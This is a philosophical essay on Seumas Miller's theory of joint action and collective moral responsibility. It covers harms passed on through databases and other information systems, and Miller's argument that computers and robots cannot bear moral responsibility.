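# Seumas Miller on collective responsibility for harms from information technology

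## Joint action and joint responsibility in Miller's theory

Seumas Miller is a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia who also holds research posts at Oxford and Delft University of Technology. HCSS's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI from a think tank in The Hague, credits him with over 250 articles and 22 books on subjects including policing, institutional corruption, the use of lethal force and cybersecurity. Much of this work rests on the claim that when people act together, they are individually and jointly responsible for the result. The responsibility does not fall on the group as a separate entity or on the machines they use.

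The claim answers what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which is that when many people have contributed to a harm, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. Miller (2018), in *Joint Epistemic Action*, describes a police database that can serve as an example. The internal affairs department of a police force keeps records of officers' employment histories, complaints, personal finances and known associates. Many police and clerical staff enter the records over the years. A separate team writes a profile of the typical corrupt officer, who has at least five years' service, many complaints, a posting in an area such as narcotics, money trouble and criminal acquaintances. An officer named O'Rourke runs the profile against the database, and the search returns O'Malley, whom neither O'Rourke nor the profile team has ever heard of. We can add to Miller's example that O'Malley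 is honest and that the force dismisses him because of the match.

Mäkelä (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, follows Christopher Kutz in listing three principles that ordinarily govern blame. A person is to blame for a harm only if something he did or failed to do made a difference to it, and only if he could have prevented it. He is not to blame for harm that another person causes, unless he induced or coerced that person. Everyone in the O'Malley case can appeal to one of these principles. The clerk who entered one of thirty complaints made no difference. The profile team had no control over who would match. O'Rourke relied on what other people had entered. Miller's response begins with an account of what it is to act together.

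### Five conditions for a joint action

Miller calls his account the collective end theory, and he has defended it since 1992. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, states it as five conditions and illustrates it with two men who lift a piano onto a truck. Call them A and B. A lifts one end and B lifts the other. They perform a joint action if and only if all of the following hold:

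1. Each acts intentionally. If B merely stumbles against the piano and happens to raise it, the two have not lifted it together.
2. Each acts if and only if he believes that the other has acted, is acting or will act. A will not heave at his end unless he thinks that B is taking the other.
3. Both have the same end, and each acts in order to realise it. Here the end is that the piano is on the truck.
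4. Each truly believes that both are doing their parts, and the belief is mutual: A believes it, B believes it, A believes that B believes it, and so on.
5. They have the same kind of mutual true belief about their dependence on each other and about their end. A knows that B wants the piano on the truck and is lifting only because A is, and B knows the same of A.

Miller's "if and only if" means that each man's lifting depends on the other's relative to the end of getting the piano onto the truck. A might also want the exercise, in which case he will try to lift his side whatever B does. And if A gives up on getting the piano onto the truck, B's lifting gives him no reason to carry on.

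In the 2018 article, Miller is less strict about what participants must believe. He allows joint actions in which people merely hope that the others will do their parts, and even successful ones in which a participant thought that the other probably would not. Taken literally, the five conditions rule those cases out. It seems best to read the conditions as describing the central case of joint action, and to treat the others as weaker forms of it.

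A and B share a collective end, and Miller's theory depends on that notion. For Miller, a collective end exists only in the minds of individuals, each of whom has it as his own end, and is not an intention belonging to the pair. Philosophers such as John Searle and Margaret Gilbert hold instead that some attitudes have the form "we intend" and cannot be reduced to attitudes of the form "I intend". On Miller's account, A intends his own lifting and has a belief about B's, but he does not need an intention about what B does.

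A collective end is a single state of affairs that A and B both aim at, and when it comes about, both have achieved their end. This differs from a set of similar private aims. When Australians get out of bed in the morning, they all do the same sort of thing, but their actions have millions of separate results.

For Miller, two people can have the same end, and one event can realise it for both, without it being a collective end. He imagines two soldiers under fire from an armed drone who see it at the same moment and both shoot at it, each with the end of destroying it. Either soldier could bring the drone down alone, so neither's having that end depends on the other's having it, and Miller concludes that they have no collective end. In the piano example, neither man can get the piano onto the truck by himself, so neither would have that end if the other did not.

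### From two people to an organisation

Miller extends the theory from one-off joint actions, such as lifting a piano, to the recurring ones that make up much of social life. Conventions, which he also calls joint procedures, are actions that people repeat in a certain type of situation to achieve a collective end. For example, drivers keep to one side of the road, each on condition that the others do, to avoid collisions. Performative conventions are a special class in which doing one thing counts as doing another. A bride and groom, for instance, marry by saying "I do" in the right circumstances. Such a convention ceases to exist if enough people flout it often enough.

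A joint institutional mechanism adds an operation that turns people's actions into a result. A simple example is tossing a coin to decide who bats first in an international cricket match, but Miller's main example is voting. The inputs are the acts of voting and of standing for office, the operation is the rule that the candidate with the most votes wins, and the output is that, say, Smith wins. This seems to be a problem for the theory, because supporters of the losing candidate, Jones, also took part and were not aiming for Smith to win.

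Miller responds by looking for the collective end at a different level of description. Smith's voters share the end that Smith wins, while Jones's voters share the end that Jones wins, and their joint action fails. But everyone who votes or stands in good faith also has the end that whoever gets the most votes wins. A performative convention then makes the winner the legitimate holder of the office, provided people accept the result.

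The same reasoning applies to LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that an administrator calculated by averaging the estimates of leading banks. The honest banks aimed at the average, whatever it turned out to be, and no bank aimed at 3 per cent. The reasoning also applies to the police database, where O'Rourke and the profile team shared the end of identifying whoever fitted the profile, and did not have to know that O'Malley existed. It matters a good deal for responsibility because it connects people to a particular result that none of them had in mind.

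To explain action by organisations, Miller adds the idea of a layered structure of joint action. His example is a cybersecurity department with three teams. A threat intelligence team gives early warning of an attack, an incident response team limits the damage, and an engineering team patches the defect that the attackers are exploiting. The members of each team act jointly towards that team's own collective end. Each team's joint action is in turn one contribution to a larger joint action, whose collective end is to mitigate the attack. Miller's analysis does not attribute a mind to the department.

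Miller supposes that the three contributions are each necessary and together sufficient. He concedes in a footnote that this is a simplification, because in most organisations some threshold set of actions is enough, and the boundaries of that set are vague. An employee of a large firm cannot achieve the firm's ends alone, so she depends on her colleagues much as A depends on B, but they may not depend on her. Her connection to the outcome is therefore weaker than in the piano case, and the theory does not specify how weak it can become before she no longer counts as a participant in the joint action.

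### What joint responsibility means

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Miller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Causal responsibility belongs to anything with causal powers, whether a volcano or a person. Moral responsibility is responsibility for morally significant actions and outcomes, and Miller holds that only human beings bear it. Institutional responsibility, which includes legal responsibility, comes with a role, such as clerk or commander.

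Miller holds that collective moral responsibility arises from joint actions and joint omissions. Each participant is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome of all the contributions. If A and B lift a piano onto a truck, A is responsible for lifting his end, and he and B are jointly responsible for the piano being on the truck.

A more serious example shows that people can be morally responsible for an act without being institutionally responsible for it. A soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb, and a drone crew sends a drone overhead. Some of the crew study the images and correctly judge that the man is a terrorist laying an explosive device. The commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Miller treats the killing as one joint action and holds the soldier and the whole crew jointly morally responsible for it. The army's rules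 may still make the commander alone institutionally responsible, whether or not those rules are good.

Before the shot, the analysts had a prospective responsibility to identify the man correctly. Had they failed, they would have been retrospectively responsible for the failure. Being responsible in either sense is not the same as being to blame. Miller thinks this crew deserves praise, since it saved innocent lives. Responsibility also differs from liability. For example, a parent may have to pay for a window that a child broke, even though the parent did nothing.

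These distinctions apply to the excuses in the O'Malley case. The clerk cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that his one entry made no difference, because nobody is accusing him of having caused the dismissal alone. But he can be responsible without deserving blame, and he probably deserves none if he entered a true complaint with due care. O'Malley might well complain that responsibility without blame is not much use to him, but it helps him identify whom to question, and he can then blame anyone he finds was careless.

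### Are groups responsible in their own right?

Many philosophers use "collective responsibility" to mean the responsibility of groups, as distinct from their members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) uses the term this way. Collectivists defend this idea, while individualists such as Miller reject it and ascribe moral responsibility only to persons.

Gilbert is among the best-known collectivists. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, Gilbert (2011) holds that people act together when they are jointly committed to pursuing a goal "as a body" and enough of them act in light of that commitment. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, and none of them can cancel it alone. Suppose Jack and Jim agree to set a fire in a dry Californian valley. Jack agreed because he knew Jim would otherwise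 attack him, and Jim agreed because a third party was threatening him. Gilbert thinks the two together may be guilty of something horrible while neither is personally culpable. She denies that there is anything "spooky" in this. Her group consists of people with a joint commitment, and she does not credit it with a mind of its own.

Philip Pettit sets stricter conditions for group responsibility. As Mäkelä reports, Pettit holds that an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a choice between better and worse options, can judge their value, and has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement. He argues that certain organised groups meet all three conditions. Part of the case rests on a voting puzzle, which Miller presents through a university tenure committee. Tenure requires excellence in research, teaching and service. Each of the three members thinks that the candidate,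 Borderline, falls short in just one area, but each picks a different area. If they vote directly on tenure, they reject Borderline by three to nil. If they vote on each area separately, Borderline wins every vote by two to one and gets tenure, although no member believes that the standard has been met. Collectivists infer that the committee has reasoned to a judgement that belongs to it and not to any of its members.

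Mäkelä and Miller (2005), in *The collectivist approach to collective moral responsibility*, reject the accounts of Gilbert, Pettit and Russell Hardin and propose joint responsibility instead. In a later summary that indicates the paper's line of argument, Mäkelä says joint commitment does not show that a group can bear responsibility independently of its members. Against Pettit, he went on to argue that even if some groups are agents, the way they are made up prevents them from having the control and autonomy that responsibility requires. Agency is not enough, he argues, since children are agents too and it is unfair to hold them morally responsible.

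Miller's own reply to the tenure puzzle is that it involves only two processes. The members vote, with the collective end of deciding the matter by that procedure, and each member reasons individually from premises to a conclusion. On his view, the committee itself carries out no further process.

Miller's case against Gilbert relies on a counterexample from his review of *Joint Commitment*, her 2014 collection. John and Mary are strangers in adjacent locked hotel rooms and cannot communicate. A device in the wall will give each of them a chocolate bar if both insert their keys within five minutes. This is common knowledge between them, so they will surely insert their keys. Miller counts this as joint action without joint commitment, since they have expressed nothing to each other and owe each other nothing. He then replaces the chocolate machine with a bomb that the two keys will defuse.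 In this version John and Mary do have joint obligations, but these come from the lives at stake.

The bomb is a better example than the chocolate case, where John may want only his own bar and Mary only hers. By Miller's test, they would then have two private ends and no joint action. Miller says that both want each to get a bar, but nothing in the story requires this.

The best reply to individualism, to my knowledge of the arguments Mäkelä collects, is David Copp's, and it starts from blame.

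Mäkelä sets out the argument in three steps. First, we sometimes rightly blame a group when it would be a mistake to blame any of its members. Second, if so, the group must be an agent over and above its members. Third, some groups are therefore such agents. Suppose, for example, that the tenure committee's only available procedure is flawed and wrongs Borderline. The members merely followed the rules, so if someone must be to blame, it can only be the committee.

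Miller answers that the members could have refused to take part. If refusing would have been worse, perhaps because the procedure treats most candidates justly, then they are jointly responsible for wronging Borderline but not culpable, since they did the right thing all things considered. This answers the tenure example well, since the example depends on the assumption that every wrong has a culprit. It is less satisfying where an organisation keeps a bad procedure for decades and every member over that time has a decent excuse. Miller then has to find people who jointly failed to change the procedure, and sometimes there may be none.

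*From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, an article in the *Journal of Law and Policy*, defends collectivism in a different way, without looking for group intentions. It treats the condition that critics impose on groups as part of one distinctly Kantian notion of moral responsibility, and proposes another notion for corporations, clubs and nation states. Miller could accept that this other notion is useful but deny that it is the one he has been discussing, in which case the disagreement may be largely verbal.

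### Contributors who do not share the end

A more damaging objection concerns the link between joint responsibility and joint action, and does not involve groups. In *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together*, Blomberg and Hindriks imagine two independent robbers watching the same bank. One wants the money behind the counter, and the other wants the customers' jewellery and phones. Alone, each would run too great a risk, because the customers might overpower the first and the staff might call the police on the second. Each has overheard the other's plan and realises that they would do better if they robbed the bank at the same time. Without speaking to each other, one goes in, the other follows, and both succeed.

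The robbers have no common end, since each wants his own haul. But each knowingly helps to bring about both robberies, and Blomberg and Hindriks hold each responsible and blameworthy for both. They conclude that Miller is mistaken to make collective responsibility depend on joint action.

This is partly a matter of definition. Blomberg and Hindriks speak of collective responsibility whenever several people are morally responsible for the same outcome, and Miller can agree that each robber is individually responsible for a harm he knowingly made possible. But then knowledge and control connect each robber to the harm, and no collective end is needed. Miller might instead say that the robbers do act jointly. Their position is much like that of John and Mary, who each need the other's move for a gain of their own. But if wanting a chocolate bar on those terms amounts to having a collective end,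 it is hard to see why wanting a bag of money does not, and then very little is required for a collective end.

Part of Miller's emphasis on joint action survives, since Blomberg and Hindriks argue that people who share an intention to do wrong are typically more blameworthy than people who do the same wrong in parallel. Their reason is that people who share an intention have wills that are more closely involved in each other's actions, though they admit that not everyone they asked had this intuition. They also reject the picture of blame as a pie, in which each extra culprit leaves a smaller slice for the rest. This is consistent with Miller's view that every participant is responsible for the whole outcome.

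The robbers at least know about each other, but police database staff who have never met can also share a collective end, provided they understand what the records are for. A temporary typist, however, might enter officers' bank details with no idea of their purpose. Miller recognises that one person can assist another without sharing the other's end or even knowing of it, and he does not count such cases as joint action. His theory therefore implies, plausibly, that the typist is responsible for her own accuracy but not jointly responsible for what happens to O'Malley.

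Denying joint responsibility seems less right when the ignorance is convenient. Suppose a company sells personal records and takes care never to ask what the buyers do with them. Its staff also do not share the buyers' end. Miller can still say that they are individually negligent. He can also appeal to institutional design, because he argues that new roles can create moral responsibilities, including joint ones, that nobody had before. A rule that made someone at the company responsible for asking would create such a responsibility. Until such a rule exists, the five conditions give no reason to hold the sellers jointly responsible with the buyers.

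## The 2008 chapter on knowledge supplied by computer systems

By 2008 philosophers had begun to discuss collective responsibility for problems such as environmental damage and extreme poverty. In *Collective Responsibility and Information and Communication Technology*, Miller (2008) saw two gaps in their work. They had written about responsibility for what people do or fail to do, but hardly about responsibility for what people come to know and pass on to others. Their discussions of responsibility in computing had also focused on individuals. Miller addressed both gaps by asking who is collectively responsible for knowledge that people communicate and retrieve through information and communication technology (ICT).

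The chapter is in *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, a collection of essays edited by van den Hoven and John Weckert. Miller is the chapter's only author, although the publisher's page lists Weckert beside him.

Miller's chapter has a narrower subject than its title suggests. It deals with systems such as databases, which can injure someone only through what a person believes after consulting them. Much of the earlier writing on responsibility and computers was about malfunctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts a classic example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the two researchers who analysed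 the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. The Therac-25 injured patients directly, but the distinction between the two kinds of case is not perfectly sharp. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose, so part of that accident was a failure to inform her.

### From telling to looking up

According to the contents list of *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, Miller starts with conventions, joint institutional mechanisms and collective ends, then turns to assertion, or telling someone that something is so. In a later paper, *Assertions, joint epistemic actions and social practices* (2016), he argues at length that assertion is a joint action. In *Epistemic institutions* (2022), he reduces the analysis to seven conditions. He calls an action epistemic if its defining end is knowledge,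 true belief or something similar.

Suppose a pharmacist tells a doctor that the right dose of a drug is 5 mg. On Miller's analysis, the pharmacist aims at the truth, so she has made a judgement about the dose, and she speaks so that the doctor will make the same judgement. The doctor trusts her, which also takes a judgement, and infers from what she says that the dose is 5 mg. If that is correct, they have a mutual true belief, which was their collective end.

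The doctor did not yet know the dose, so he cannot have been aiming to believe that it is 5 mg. But he and the pharmacist can share the end that he learns the correct dose, whatever it is, just as voters in an election can share an end that leaves the result open. Miller also says that an assertion that is false, or that the hearer does not believe, is still an assertion but fails as a joint action. So when Miller holds people jointly responsible for false information, he holds them responsible for a failed joint action.

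Miller argues that people can be responsible for their judgements, even though they do not seem to choose what they believe. He gives the example of an exam candidate who works through a series of calculations and concludes that the answer is zero. Logic compels her conclusion, but in his view she still judges freely, just as someone who acts for an overwhelming reason still acts freely. Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, also claims that hearers have a moral right that speakers aim at the truth, whether or not their community accepts that they do.

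Miller then moves from telling to storing and retrieving information. In his 2018 article, he argues that when an officer looks something up in a police database, the people who entered the data are in effect informing him, though they may not know who he is or when he is reading. Many people may have contributed to what he finds, so he may have more than one informant. It is also possible that nobody remembers the information any longer. In *Epistemic institutions*, Miller counts the information in court records and similar sources as public knowledge because people can acquire it, even if nobody currently has it.

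Computers complicate this further, because a search can combine old entries into information that nobody entered. For example, no clerk asserted that O'Malley fitted the profile of a corrupt officer. For Miller, that match is the output of a joint mechanism. So what appears on O'Rourke's screen is either something people entered or the result of an operation on what they entered, and neither requires the computer to have told him anything.

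### The argument step by step

In the second half of the chapter, Miller moves from responsibility in general to collective moral responsibility, then to responsibility for information, and finally to responsibility for information that people handle with ICT. In their introduction, Van den Hoven and Weckert report his conclusion that the people involved, such as systems designers and software engineers, rather than the computers, have collective moral responsibility "for any epistemic outcomes". They call this a nontrivial result because philosophers were already discussing whether computers could be morally responsible.

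The argument can be reconstructed as follows, with the first three premises in the form that Miller gives them elsewhere:

1. People who take part in a joint action are each responsible for their own contribution, and jointly responsible for the outcome.
2. When one person tells another something, they perform a joint action whose collective end is that they both believe the truth.
3. When some people store information and others retrieve it, they also perform a joint action of this kind, even if they never meet.
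4. This remains so when they do it by means of a computer system, and the people who design and program the system take part in the joint action too.
5. Computers do not bear moral responsibility.
6. Therefore the people, and not the computers, are jointly responsible for what the system leads its users to believe.

Premise 5 needs its own defence, since Johnson and Powers argue in the next chapter of the book that computer systems can be moral agents. But even if we grant premise 5, premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. A carpenter who builds a library's shelves helps people store and retrieve information, but nobody would hold him responsible for errors in the books. An engineer is different to the extent that her choices affect what readers see, such as which entries a search returns and whether a warning appears beside them. Premise 4 is plausible for her, but much less so for the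 people who made the keyboard.

### A wrong dose

An invented example, not Miller's, helps test the argument. A pharmacologist who writes entries for a drug database correctly works out that a drug's starting dose is 5 mg and writes "5.0 mg" in her notes. A data clerk misses the decimal point and types 50. The engineer who designed the entry form did not include a check for unusually large doses, so the form accepts the number. Two years later, a doctor who has never prescribed the drug looks it up and prescribes 50 mg, and the patient suffers kidney damage.

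Each of the four bears some individual responsibility. The author judged the dose correctly, but she is responsible for how she wrote it down and for whether she read the published entry. The clerk is responsible for copying accurately, but not for knowing any pharmacology. The engineer needed to know that clerks mistype, though not what the dose should be, and she is responsible for a form that accepted a tenfold error. The doctor is responsible for accepting what she read and for writing the prescription.

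If Miller's premises are true, all four are also jointly responsible for the doctor's false belief, and the clerk cannot claim to be responsible only for a keystroke. Boyd Millar (a different philosopher from Miller) makes a similar point in *Shared Epistemic Responsibility* about a group that attacks someone. A member who only shoved the victim once shares responsibility for the whole harm, though he may be less to blame than the others. The clerk might likewise be less to blame than the engineer if he was typing his four-hundredth entry of the day and she had ignored complaints about the form.

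The conclusion of the 2008 chapter is about epistemic outcomes, which here means the false belief. It does not cover the kidney damage, which happened because the doctor acted on that belief. To show that the others are also jointly responsible for the injury, Miller would need something like the "chain of institutional action" he describes in *Epistemic institutions*. In his example, detectives establish who committed a crime and a jury then reaches a verdict. Each group has its own end, but they also share the further end that the guilty are convicted and the innocent are not, and they share responsibility if that end is not achieved. Similarly, the database staff and the doctor might share the end that patients receive safe treatment.

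This case does not fit Miller's chains exactly, because in them the institution's rules require the next stage to follow once one is complete. Police who arrest a suspect, for example, must charge or release him within a set time. A doctor is not obliged to prescribe a drug because someone has published its dose. The case for joint responsibility is therefore weaker for the injury than for the belief, although the staff can hardly say they did not expect doctors to act on what they read.

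The company that publishes the database would not be morally responsible, since Miller denies that corporations are moral agents. But he accepts that they can be legally liable, so on his view the patient could still sue it.

### Do designers and later users share an end?

Premises 3 and 4 require the doctor to have a collective end with people she has never heard of, and one of them may have left the company before she qualified. Miller's treatment of unknown content deals with part of this problem. The engineer only needed to have the end that whoever looked up a drug would find the right dose. She did not need to have this doctor or this drug in mind, just as O'Rourke did not need to have O'Malley in mind.

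The doctor must also have that end. The closest parallel is Miller's account of LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate, in the 2018 article. He says that the banks that submit estimates and the people who rely on the rate in their contracts share the end of having LIBOR serve as a benchmark. Without both groups, he argues, LIBOR would have no point and would cease to exist. A drug database likewise needs people to compile it, and it would have no point if nobody consulted it.

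But the dependence is one-sided, as in a large firm. The doctor needs the database staff, who would have done the same work even if she had become a lawyer.

In his 2005 paper on artefacts, Miller links designers to users, but he does not claim that designing an object and using it make up a single joint action. In the paradigm case, he says, an artefact is a physical object that members of a social group have designed for agents in that group to use to achieve certain outcomes, and that they do use in that way. His examples are things like screwdrivers and coins. Designing a thing for other people to use is not enough for joint action. If it were, the designer of a screwdriver would be acting jointly with everyone who ever turned a screw with it, and would share responsibility for any faulty work they did with it.

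The person who wrote the database entry is more closely connected to the doctor than that. She and the doctor both want the doctor to have a true belief about the dose, which requires the doctor to trust the entry. The engineer's connection is less clear, since she may have cared only that the software displayed whatever the staff typed.

Miller could treat this as the engineering team's own collective end within a layered structure. In *Epistemic institutions*, he says that most participants in such a structure must also have adopted its ultimate end, though they need not think about it often. He allows them to hold it under different descriptions, and says that in some cases it is more accurate to speak of a set of overlapping individual ends. This makes it easier to include the engineer, but it somewhat weakens the argument. Miller's original definition required everyone to aim at the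 same state of affairs. If overlapping ends are enough, it is less clear how a collective end differs from a set of private ends that happen to fit together.

What people use the system for also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often use technology in ways its designers did not foresee, and Miller acknowledges that criminals could use profiling to find easy targets. Suppose an insurer combines the drug database with its customers' pharmacy bills to work out which of them are seriously ill. The database staff do not share that end on any reading, so premise 4 is false in this case. The conclusion about "any epistemic outcomes" therefore seems too strong. Miller's argument supports joint responsibility for what a system leads people to believe when they use it for roughly the purpose its makers intended.

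### Trusting what one cannot check

The doctor could not have seen from her screen that a clerk had missed a decimal point. It may seem unfair to hold her responsible for believing the information in the database, especially as careful doctors use drug databases to check doses.

Her position is common. Judges in several American states have relied on software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend without fully understanding how it does so, in part because the method was proprietary. People can also trust a system so much that they discount what they know themselves. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had a sophisticated system for tracking aircraft, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military plane and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two other warships nearby had identified the airliner correctly, but their captains did not object because they thought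 the system had given the *Vincennes* information they lacked.

Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, worries that people who depend on computers in this way can no longer think for themselves about what to do or account to others for what they have done. He therefore assigns both users and IT professionals what he calls meta-task responsibility, a higher-order responsibility to make sure that one can fulfil one's ordinary responsibilities. In our example, the doctor may not be at fault for failing to detect this particular error. But she should have found out beforehand whether anyone reviews the entries, and the engineer should have made that easy for her to find out.

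Miller's later work gives a different reason for including the doctor. If trusting is a judgement, and judgements are free actions, then she did something when she accepted the figure of 50 mg, and she is a participant in the joint action rather than merely its victim. This seems right, but it does not show that she was in a position to judge well. She could not go back over the calculations, as the exam candidate in Miller's example could. Miller would presumably say that, like the members of the tenure committee, she is jointly responsible for the false belief but not culpable.

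Millar's work helps with the question of how much she is to blame. The 2008 chapter has attracted little discussion. PhilArchive, an index of philosophical work, lists only two papers that cite Miller's chapter, both by Millar. The list is incomplete, since Miller cites the chapter himself. Miller also later developed the idea of joint epistemic action in several papers, including *Collective Responsibility, Epistemic Action and Climate Change* (2011). In *Shared Epistemic Responsibility*, Millar mentions the chapter only in a footnote, for the claim that groups can be jointly morally responsible for joint epistemic actions. His own subject is epistemic blame, which a person can deserve without having done anything morally wrong. For example, a patient might believe on one person's word that positive thinking will cure him, and be happier for it. Millar thinks the patient is still epistemically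 to blame for settling for such weak evidence.

Unlike Miller, Millar starts from the view that people cannot directly control their beliefs, only actions that influence them, such as looking for more evidence or avoiding a bad source. In *The Information Environment and Blameworthy Beliefs*, Millar argues that a person who fails to do these things may have an excuse, either because they would be too difficult or because she did not know she needed to do them. The excuse can be partial. Someone who installs software without reading its long terms of use is perhaps a little to blame, but less than if the terms were short and clear.

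Millar uses this to excuse many of the people who pick up wild falsehoods from social media. The excuse seems even stronger for our doctor, who went to a source she had good reason to trust. It would be weaker if she prescribed the drug every week, because then a dose ten times the usual one should have made her stop.

An excuse for the individual may not extend to the group. Miller says that if two people come across a drowning man who is too heavy for either to save alone, they have a shared obligation to save him together, and he thinks obligations to seek information work the same way. A single doctor cannot audit a drug database between appointments, but the doctors and pharmacists of a hospital could compare a sample of its entries with another reference work, and perhaps they ought to. If they never did, and had no excuse, Miller's view implies that the doctor could be blameworthy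 for her false belief as a member of the group, even though she could not have been expected to find the error alone.

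## Why Miller denies that computers and robots share responsibility

Miller's 2008 argument depends on the premise that computers do not bear moral responsibility. He defends that premise in later work, beginning with a short conference paper, *Robots, Institutional Roles and Collective Ends* (2023), and continuing in two 2025 articles, one on robots and joint action and the other on autonomous weapons. His examples range from machines that move furniture to armed drones, but he makes much the same claims about AI systems in general.

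Taken together, the papers contain roughly this argument:

1. Robots cannot recognise moral properties, such as innocence or duty, so they cannot act for moral reasons.
2. Robots do not choose their ultimate ends.
3. Anything with these limitations is not a moral agent.
4. Only a moral agent can hold an institutional role in the full sense.
5. Only a moral agent can bear moral responsibility, whether individual or joint.
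6. Therefore robots do not hold institutional roles in the full sense, and they bear no responsibility for what they do, alone or with people.

### Moral properties, ends and roles

In support of premise 1, Miller says that robots are not conscious, feel neither pleasure nor pain, and do not care about anything, including themselves. He understands caring as a combination of beliefs, intentions and emotions that moves a person to act. He also uses Kant's distinction between complying with a moral rule and complying for the sake of it. A robot sentry might never shoot a civilian, but the civilian's innocence would not be its reason for holding fire, since it cannot recognise innocence.

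Under premise 2, a robot can still choose means. For example, a driverless car may pick the route to a destination that a person has chosen. Miller adds that the ends of institutions are usually vague, so people have to keep working out more specifically what they are. In 1945 the end for the United States was to win the war, and President Truman had to decide whether that meant dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Miller argues that machine learning could not have predicted this in any detail from past bombing, because nothing like it had happened before.

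The example shows that the decision was hard to predict, but not that a machine could not make one like it. Premise 2 cannot establish much by itself, because many people serve ends they did not choose. Miller holds a police records clerk responsible for her part, even though she did not decide what the police are for. Her ability to reject those ends, for example by resigning, must be what matters.

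Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives a better reason for treating machines differently. He argues that designers fix the beliefs and desires on which a machine bases its choices, so the machine is much like a person who has been secretly manipulated. People also design companies, but Courtenage thinks companies avoid this problem because they draw on the free choices of their human members. He concedes that a machine with a sufficiently loose design might be free enough to be responsible, but it is unclear how loose the design would have to be.

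Premise 4 relies on a distinction between two kinds of role. For Miller, an organisational role need only be a set of recurring tasks that fit together with other tasks. Two robots that store furniture in a warehouse could fill such roles. An institutional role, such as police officer or teacher, also carries rights and duties, many of which are moral. A police officer's right to arrest a suspect derives partly from the good of community security and is limited by the duty not to take innocent life. Superiors also have authority over the officer. People can control a robot, but Miller thinks they cannot have authority over it, because authority involves rights and duties.

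As for premise 5, Miller says that robots cannot justify their conduct to anyone and that nobody can punish them. A chatbot will produce a justification on request. Miller has to deny that this is a real justification, and he relies on premise 1 to do so.

### Analyst and Operator

In his article on autonomous weapons, Miller asks whether two machines could at least act jointly. He reduces the drone crew from his earlier example to two people. Analyst judges from the video that the man is laying a bomb, and Operator kills the man based on Analyst's report.

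When Analyst and Operator are both human, Miller finds that their actions and their ends depend on each other. Operator will fire only if Analyst reports that the man is laying a bomb, and Analyst would not report this without reasonably believing that Operator would then fire. They share the end that the man be killed if and only if he is known to be laying a bomb. Neither would have this end if the other did not, since neither could achieve it alone. So it is a collective end, and the killing is a joint action.

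If both are machines, Operator still will not fire unless Analyst identifies a bomb-layer, but Analyst can identify him whether or not Operator is going to fire, so the dependence runs only one way. Each machine has its own pre-programmed "end", and the two are causally connected, but there is no collective end. In the robots article, Miller allowed that two robots lifting a piano perform a "joint doing", in which each does its part in the service of interdependent functions. In the later weapons article, he doubts that machines can perform even a joint doing.

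The contrast depends too much on how Miller sets up the case. A human analyst might well report a bomb-layer when nobody was ready to fire, if only to warn the soldiers nearby. And an engineer could program the machine Analyst to send its report only when the machine Operator was ready to fire, which would make the dependence mutual.

Miller also argues from the case of a weapon that fires only if two machines both pull the trigger. If each is to pull if and only if the other does, each waits for the other and neither pulls. One machine could control the other, but then the control would no longer be joint. People can resolve such a deadlock by negotiating. But Miller's own conditions for joint action let a person act on the belief that the other person *will* act, and a machine could act on a signal that the other machine is about to pull. This pattern of dependence therefore does not distinguish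 people from machines. If anything does, it is that people have ends, while machines have only functions, and that people exercise a different kind of control.

Miller calls the lesser kind of control "machine control". A system has machine control if it causes something else to do things, uses data in doing so, selects among options according to circumstances, corrects itself through feedback, and operates somewhat independently of other controllers. A drone that finds its own targets controls its weapon in this sense, but a billiard ball that knocks another forward does not control the second ball.

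Human control requires three more things. The controller must understand the nature and limits of the control, including its moral significance. The controller must also have free will, which involves at least being able to do otherwise, and not just at random, and must respond to reasons as reasons, including moral ones.

Miller's reasoning also applies when a human is paired with a machine. If a human Operator fires because of a machine Analyst's report, the same death may achieve the person's end and fulfil the machine's function. Miller is willing to call this a joint "action/doing". But only the person is capable of human control, so of the two only the person can be responsible for the killing.

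### Surrogates and cooperative robots

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers (2009) model the agency of computers on that of a person who acts on behalf of someone else. They think philosophers have looked for the wrong kind of agency by assuming that a computer could be a moral agent only if it had something like human intelligence, rationality or consciousness. A lawyer or stockbroker, for example, pursues the client's interests, not her own, within the limits of a role. A computer program likewise pursues its user's interests, within certain constraints and with information that the user supplies. Johnson and Powers suggest that society should develop standards of diligence for such programs, as it has for human agents.

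The comparison between lawyers and programs is good up to a point, but a lawyer can also refuse. If her client asks her to lie to the court, she can decline or withdraw from the case, and we would blame her if she did not. She can do this because she was a moral agent before she took the role. The comparison does not show that a program has this capacity.

The disagreement with Miller is narrower than it looks because, as van den Hoven and Weckert note, Johnson and Powers leave open whether computer systems can be morally responsible. One could therefore accept that computers are moral agents in Johnson and Powers's sense and still agree with Miller about who is responsible. Johnson took a more cautious line in *Computer systems*, whose subtitle describes them as "moral entities but not moral agents". There she holds that the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to an action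 and that all three call for moral evaluation. Miller could accept this if evaluating the artefact means asking whether it is a good thing to have built. Fabio Tollon, who discusses Johnson's later work with Noorman, accepts surrogate agency but has reservations about calling artificial systems autonomous agents. In that work, Johnson and Noorman point out that engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without much human control, whereas moral philosophers use the word for something that grounds responsibility.

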